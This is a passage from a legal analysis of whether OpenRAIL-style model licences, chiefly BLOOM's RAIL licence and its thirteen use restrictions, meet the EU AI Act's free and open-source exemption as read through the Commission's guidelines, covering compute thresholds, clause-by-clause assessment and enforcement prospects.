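A subtler version would allow safety terms but stop the provider from enforcing them through intellectual property rights, leaving only a claim for breach of contract. This gives paragraphs 80 and 84 some effect each. It is also consistent with the guarantee at the start of paragraph 80, which a provider would break if it sued a user for copyright infringement over a forbidden use. But the "any restrictions" sentence in paragraph 80 excludes contractual limits too, so paragraph 84 has to override at least that sentence. If it does, there is little reason to think it doesn't also allow enforcement through copyright, especially as paragraph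 77 describes open-source licensing as a use of copyright.

It is therefore fairly clear that the guidelines are better read as containing an exception. The exception is not necessarily wide, because paragraph 80 remains the rule and applies to a restriction that fails any of paragraph 84's tests.

### How readers took the guidelines

Hugging Face, which hosts most of the models in question, published a guide on 4 August 2025. It wrote the guide with the Linux Foundation and Mozilla, according to MLex's *Hugging Face releases EU AI Act guide for open-source developers* (2025). Hugging Face's *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) lists "acceptable use restrictions" among the terms that disqualify a licence and cites paragraph 83. That paragraph doesn't mention such restrictions, and the guide should have cited paragraph 80 instead, at least for restrictions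 that paragraph 84 doesn't allow.

The guide then notes, as a qualification of the general rule, that paragraph 84 may permit specific and proportionate safety restrictions. It describes the test as whether "the licensor believes there could be" a significant risk. That is much easier to meet than the Commission's wording, which mentions neither belief nor possibility. The guide predicts that the Apache and MIT licences will qualify, along with OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for models. It gives Llama 3-8B as an example of a model that isn't exempt, and it doesn't say whether OpenRAIL qualifies.

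Law firms differed mainly in how much attention they gave the new sentence. Orrick called it significant and a change in the regulator's position, but warned that the Commission would probably apply its new interpretation strictly. A week later, Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft with the final text, again identified the safety terms as a notable change. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) says that a licence must allow use for any purpose but, "notably", may contain proportionate safety terms.

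Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) mentions that some restrictions are compatible with the exemption, but gives examples only of terms that are incompatible. Slaughter and May's note covers the rules on use and redistribution and the disqualifying terms, but doesn't discuss paragraph 84. A client who read only that note would probably conclude that OpenRAIL licenses don't qualify. Both are short client notes, though, so leaving out a sentence doesn't mean that the firm rejects it.

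The strict version has also persisted among researchers. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (November 2026), a paper on how Hugging Face users refer to the Act, says that a model must "allow usage without restrictions" to benefit from the exemption. This reflects paragraph 80 but omits paragraph 84.

Hugging Face, Orrick and Freshfields all treat paragraph 84 as a real permission, and none suggests that paragraph 80 cancels it. But none applies paragraph 84 to an OpenRAIL licence, so they support the exception in principle and offer little help with its scope.

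The organisations with the most at stake have published less about the guidelines. Open Future's *European Commission clarifies conditions for benefiting from exceptions* is a neutral notice about the April draft. The Open Source Initiative and Muñoz Ferrandis both wrote about use restrictions before the guidelines appeared, so neither was responding to paragraph 84.

### Who has the last word

In paragraph 9, the Commission acknowledges that the guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The same paragraph states that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines and that each case will need its own assessment. Its shorter *General FAQ* repeats this but doesn't clarify how use restrictions are treated, because it requires a "truly free and open-source license" without mentioning safety terms.

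Paragraph 84 therefore gives a provider a good defence against the Commission, which alone enforces these duties, but a weaker one before the Court. The judges would start from Article 53(2) and recital 102, which specifies that users can "freely" use the model. The Commission's guidance cannot widen the exemption. If the Court decided that a free and open-source licence cannot contain use restrictions, models under OpenRAIL licences would not qualify for the exemption, despite paragraph 84.

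The Court may not get the chance to rule on this for some time. The most direct route to a ruling is for a provider to challenge a fine from the Commission, but if the Commission accepts a licence's safety terms, it has no reason to fine the provider over them.

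## Testing OpenRAIL clauses against the guidelines, August 2025 to December 2026

BLOOM, the language model for which BigScience wrote its first licence, is a good test case because its developers published so much about how they trained and licensed it. They released it under the BigScience RAIL License v1.0, dated 19 May 2022 (BigScience, 2022). BigScience describes the general OpenRAIL-M licence that followed in August as almost the same, so most of the results below apply to both.

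### Is BLOOM a general-purpose model?

For large language models of BLOOM's type, the European Commission suggests estimating the training operations as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training run. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, give 176.247 billion parameters and 366 billion tokens:

6 × (176.247 × 10^9) × (366 × 10^9) ≈ 3.87 × 10^23

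That is almost four times the Commission's threshold of 10^23 for a general-purpose model, but far below the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware. BLOOM's training took about 1.08 million chip-hours, on chips with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. The developers' fastest configuration reached half that speed, which would give a total of about 6.1 × 10^23 operations if sustained throughout training. This is probably too high, since the fastest rate is unlikely to have been the average, but both methods put BLOOM above the threshold.

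BigScience also released five smaller BLOOM models. By the same formula, the largest of them, with 7.1 billion parameters, took about 1.4 × 10^22 operations to train, a seventh of the threshold. It would normally not count as a general-purpose model, so its provider wouldn't need the exemption. Newer small models can cross the threshold because developers now train them on far more text. One of the Commission's examples does so with only 600 million parameters because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

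Most people who adapt BLOOM are unlikely to reach the one-third threshold at which the Commission treats a modifier as a new provider. BigScience's own fine-tuned version, BLOOMZ, used 13 billion further tokens, less than 4% of the original number.

### Does the Act apply to BLOOM at all?

A provider has duties only if it places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it, for payment or free of charge, "in the course of a commercial activity". BigScience can reasonably argue that it never did so. It was a research collaboration with more than 1,200 registered participants, and a French public grant supplied the computing time. The Commission has also written that models trained by non-commercial groups purely for research are not representative of the models the Act should cover.

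On the other hand, the Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. BLOOM's licence permits commercial use, and a company, Hugging Face, was one of BigScience's founding members. The Commission would have to decide the question on the facts.

It would also have to decide who the provider is. The Commission usually treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider, though the provider may be the consortium itself. The licence names only "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor.

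If the Act applies to BLOOM, its provider must comply by 2 August 2027. The Commission doesn't expect providers of models this old to retrain them. Providers may leave gaps in their account of the training data if the information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they disclose and justify the gaps. This helps with the copyright policy and the training summary, the two duties that remain even for open-source models.

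BLOOM seems to meet the exemption's other conditions, so whether it qualifies depends on its licence. The weights are public and free, and a model card describes the technical specifications, intended uses and limitations.

### The thirteen use restrictions

According to Le Scao and colleagues, BigScience based the restrictions on its own ethical charter and the model card. Paragraph 84 of the guidelines allows specific, proportionate safety terms for uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The Commission has not published an assessment of these clauses, so the results below come from applying the guidelines' wording to each clause.

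| Restricted use | Main consideration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Breaking any applicable law | Neither specific nor limited to safety | Likely fails |
| 2. Exploiting or harming minors | Serious harm, clearly described | Likely passes |
| 3. Spreading verifiably false information to harm others | Requires an intention to harm | Likely passes |
| 4. Spreading personal information that can be used to harm someone | Many ordinary details could be | Uncertain |
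| 5. Publishing text without disclosing that a machine wrote it | Covers harmless text | Likely fails |
| 6. Defaming, disparaging or harassing others | Disparagement includes fair criticism | Likely fails |
| 7. Impersonating others | No exception for consent or parody | Uncertain |
| 8. Fully automated decisions that harm legal rights or create obligations | Includes routine contracts | Uncertain |
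| 9. Discriminating on social behaviour or predicted personality | Resembles the Act's ban on social scoring | Likely passes |
| 10. Exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to distort behaviour harmfully | Resembles another ban in the Act | Likely passes |
| 11. Discriminating on legally protected characteristics | Protects a fundamental right | Likely passes |
| 12. Medical advice and interpreting medical results | Covers a whole field | Uncertain |
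| 13. Justice, law enforcement, immigration and asylum | Covers several whole fields | Uncertain |

The five clauses that likely pass describe conduct that EU law already treats as dangerous. Clause 10 closely follows the wording of a prohibition in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which BigScience could have read before writing its licence. The Commission could hardly object that this use isn't risky enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also supports clause 2. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material and systems that lack adequate safeguards against it.

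Perens's objection that licences don't need to prohibit crime is weak here, because paragraph 84 requires a restriction to be specific and proportionate but doesn't require it to add anything to existing law. A ban on something already illegal takes very little freedom away from users, which helps make it proportionate.

Clause 1, which forbids any illegal use, is harder to justify by that reasoning because it covers every national, state and local law, whatever its subject. If a government makes it a crime to criticise officials, a journalist who uses BLOOM to draft such criticism there breaches the licence as well as the local law. The clause doesn't fit the description of a specific safety term, though the Commission might overlook it as boilerplate.

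Clause 5 requires users to disclose that a machine wrote the text "in any context". In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion that the BigScience member yjernite opened on Hugging Face, a researcher objected that this affects the whole field of linguistic steganography, which studies how to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Labeling the text as machine-written would reveal the method. The clause would also apply to a novelist who used BLOOM for a few lines of dialogue. The Act's disclosure duty for text is much narrower. It covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

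Most of clause 6 is defensible, but the word "disparage" covers an unfavourable restaurant review. Freedom of expression is itself a fundamental right, so a ban on criticism is hard to justify as a way of protecting fundamental rights.

Better drafting would fix the clauses on personal information, impersonation and automated decisions. BigScience improved the impersonation clause in OpenRAIL-M, which forbids impersonating people only "without their consent". Clause 8 is partly sound, since a machine that refuses someone a benefit with no human involved can affect their rights. But it also covers any automated decision that "creates or modifies a binding, enforceable obligation", which would include software automatically reordering office supplies.

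### Medicine, law enforcement and asylum

The bans on whole fields are the hardest to judge. Paragraph 84 permits restrictions on "domains", so a ban isn't excessive just because it covers a whole field. The Act treats many uses of AI in law enforcement, migration, asylum and justice as high-risk. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for those uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and until then a licence restriction partly substitutes for them.

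BLOOM's test results also give some support to clause 13. Le Scao and colleagues report a score of 45.6 on a standard measure of translation quality from French to English, but only 1.3 from Swahili to Yoruba. If an immigration official used BLOOM to translate an asylum seeker's statement between poorly supported languages, errors could lead to that person being denied protection. The scores are the kind of objective evidence that paragraph 84 seems to call for.

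But clause 13 covers much more than that danger. It forbids generating information for use in these fields, so it also stops a defence lawyer from using the model to summarise old judgments and a charity from using it to draft an asylum application in French. A narrower clause could forbid only using the model to predict crime or judge whether an applicant is telling the truth. BigScience mentions crime prediction only as an example of what the clause forbids.

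The restrictions also apply to modified versions. If a company fine-tunes BLOOM on Yoruba and shows through thorough testing that it now translates well, the company still can't offer it to an asylum office, even though the original reason for the ban has largely gone.

Clause 12 has the same problem, and paragraph 84 doesn't list health among the interests that justify a restriction. EU law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to show that software intended for diagnosis is safe, which makes it harder to argue that a complete ban is necessary. A milder clause could forbid medical use unless the product complies with that law.

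BigScience's best reply is that it cannot examine every later use of a model it gave away. A flat ban is also easy to understand and treats everyone alike, while a clause full of exceptions would leave users unsure what is allowed. This argument has some force, since proportionality doesn't always require case-by-case assessment. But an exception for products that meet existing safety law would give BigScience no extra work. Both clauses are therefore probably too broad as written, though clause 13 is easier to defend because it protects fundamental rights, which paragraph 84 expressly mentions.

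### The pass-on clause and the duty to update

Several of the licence's conditions on distribution are ordinary open-source terms. Distributors must hand over a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed and keep copyright notices. Paragraphs 80 and 82 allow these conditions.

The pass-on clause adds no restrictions of its own, so it should be acceptable to the extent that the restrictions it passes on are, provided that paragraph 82 lets safety terms follow a model at all. The clause's reach is a bigger problem, because it covers some models that contain none of BLOOM's weights. If a developer trains a separate model to imitate answers written by BLOOM, the licence counts the new model as a derivative and requires the developer to impose the thirteen restrictions on that model's users. Paragraph 80 allows terms that carry over to "derivatives" but doesn't define the word. Copyleft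 normally depends on copying or adapting protected material, so the Commission may not have meant to include models that only learned from another model's output.

Section 7 of the licence creates a separate problem. It lets the licensor update the model electronically, and change its output through those updates, even if the user has done nothing wrong. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Section 7 also lets the licensor block forbidden uses remotely. That power is no more objectionable than the restriction it enforces, although the licensor would in effect decide for itself whether a user had broken the licence.

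The duty to update fails paragraph 80 because it interferes with use of the model and has nothing to do with crediting the developer or preserving the terms of distribution. A researcher may need the 2022 model to reproduce a 2022 experiment, and a company may want to keep a version it has already tested rather than install one that behaves differently. BigScience could argue that this is a safety term because updates may repair dangerous faults, but the duty applies to every update, including one that only makes the model faster. Limiting it to urgent safety fixes would bring it much closer to paragraph 84.

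### Can one bad clause disqualify the licence?

On a strict reading, a single restriction that fails paragraph 84's tests can disqualify a licence, even if all its other restrictions are reasonable, because paragraph 80 still applies to the one that fails.

BLOOM's licence provides that if a court holds one provision invalid, the rest stay in force. A clause that fails the guidelines is still valid, so this provision doesn't remove it. The clause counts against the licence because it still binds users.

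On the wording alone, BLOOM's licence probably doesn't qualify for the exemption, but the Commission could take a more lenient view. It promises to assess each case on its specifics, and it asks only that a licence "generally" permit use for any purpose. An official might conclude that BLOOM's licence does so, and that a research project shouldn't lose its exemption over a word like "disparage". This would be sensible in practice, but no provider could count on it.

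A drafter could fairly easily fix these faults in a new licence by deleting the bans on illegal use and undisclosed machine-generated text, removing the word "disparage", narrowing the five uncertain clauses and limiting the duty to update. Changing BLOOM's existing terms might be harder, because BigScience would need agreement from whoever holds rights in the model.

### Licences that fail on other grounds

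A research-only RAIL and the Llama 2 licence would still not qualify if their lists of harmful uses were edited, because paragraph 83 disqualifies both for other reasons. Llama 2's user threshold may also breach the separate condition on monetisation if the licence required above that threshold costs money, since the Commission treats a model as monetised when use is free only up to a certain scale.

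OpenRAIL avoids both problems. BigCode, a research project on models that write code, describes openness in the preamble to its OpenRAIL-M licence as the freedom to use, modify and commercially share a model without paying royalties. The Commission requires all of that too, but its idea of openness differs from BigCode's because it also examines what people may use the model for.

### Are developers dropping use restrictions?

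DeepSeek, which dropped its use restrictions between V3 and R1, is the clearest example. The guidelines cannot explain the change, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, three months before the Commission published its draft of them. The Act was already in force, but there is no clear evidence that it influenced DeepSeek. A company that wants others to adopt its models also has commercial reasons to choose a familiar licence.

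The counts by McDuff and colleagues record which licences developers chose but not why, so it is still unknown whether many developers have chosen Apache or MIT to be sure of the exemption.

### Enforcement and legal changes

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers, demand information, evaluate models, and order providers to take corrective measures or withdraw a model. There appears to be no public decision yet on whether any licence qualifies as free and open-source, which is unsurprising after four months. The Commission has promised a collaborative and gradual approach, and providers of older models still have time to comply.

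The first case might come from a complaint. Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model have a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. A start-up that wanted more documentation for an OpenRAIL model could argue that the provider wrongly claimed the exemption, and the AI Office would then have to consider the licence. A provider that doesn't want to wait for a complaint can ask the AI Office for help in meeting its obligations.

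The guidelines appear unchanged since July 2025. The Commission has committed to reviewing them when experience, including from enforcement and Court of Justice rulings, makes this necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. The policy in paragraph 84 could therefore change after a provider relying on it has released its model.

Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 but left "free and open-source licence" undefined. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Articles 53(2) and 54(6) are unchanged. The amendments mostly concerned deadlines, high-risk systems and enforcement, so supporters of OpenRAIL would have little basis for citing the unchanged text as acceptance of the Commission's reading in paragraph 84.

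One amendment makes the undefined phrase "free and open-source licence" matter more, particularly for smaller models. Under the revised Article 25(4), anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk AI system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical help it needs. The European Union also added fines for breaching this duty. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, which doesn't need the exemption in Article 53(2), might therefore need this one if a company built it into a high-risk system. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25 and could interpret the phrase again there.

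In June 2026, the Commission also published *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) as part of a package of measures to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. According to the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, the document defines "open source" consistently with the Open Source Initiative's definition for software, which OpenRAIL does not meet.

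The strategy does not seem to have settled what open-source AI means. Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* (2026) discusses the Commission's support for open-source AI models but mentions no definition of them, and it criticises the strategy for focusing on code and leaving out data and other shared resources. Two months after the package, *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) still described the definition as unsettled and urged the EU to adopt the Open Source Initiative's definition as the minimum standard for funding.

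Opponents of use restrictions can cite the strategy as evidence of what the Commission ordinarily means by open source. But the strategy is a policy document, so it doesn't amend the Act or withdraw paragraph 84. The Commission could, without contradicting itself, exempt a model with a few safety restrictions from paperwork and still refuse to count it as open source when awarding grants or public contracts.
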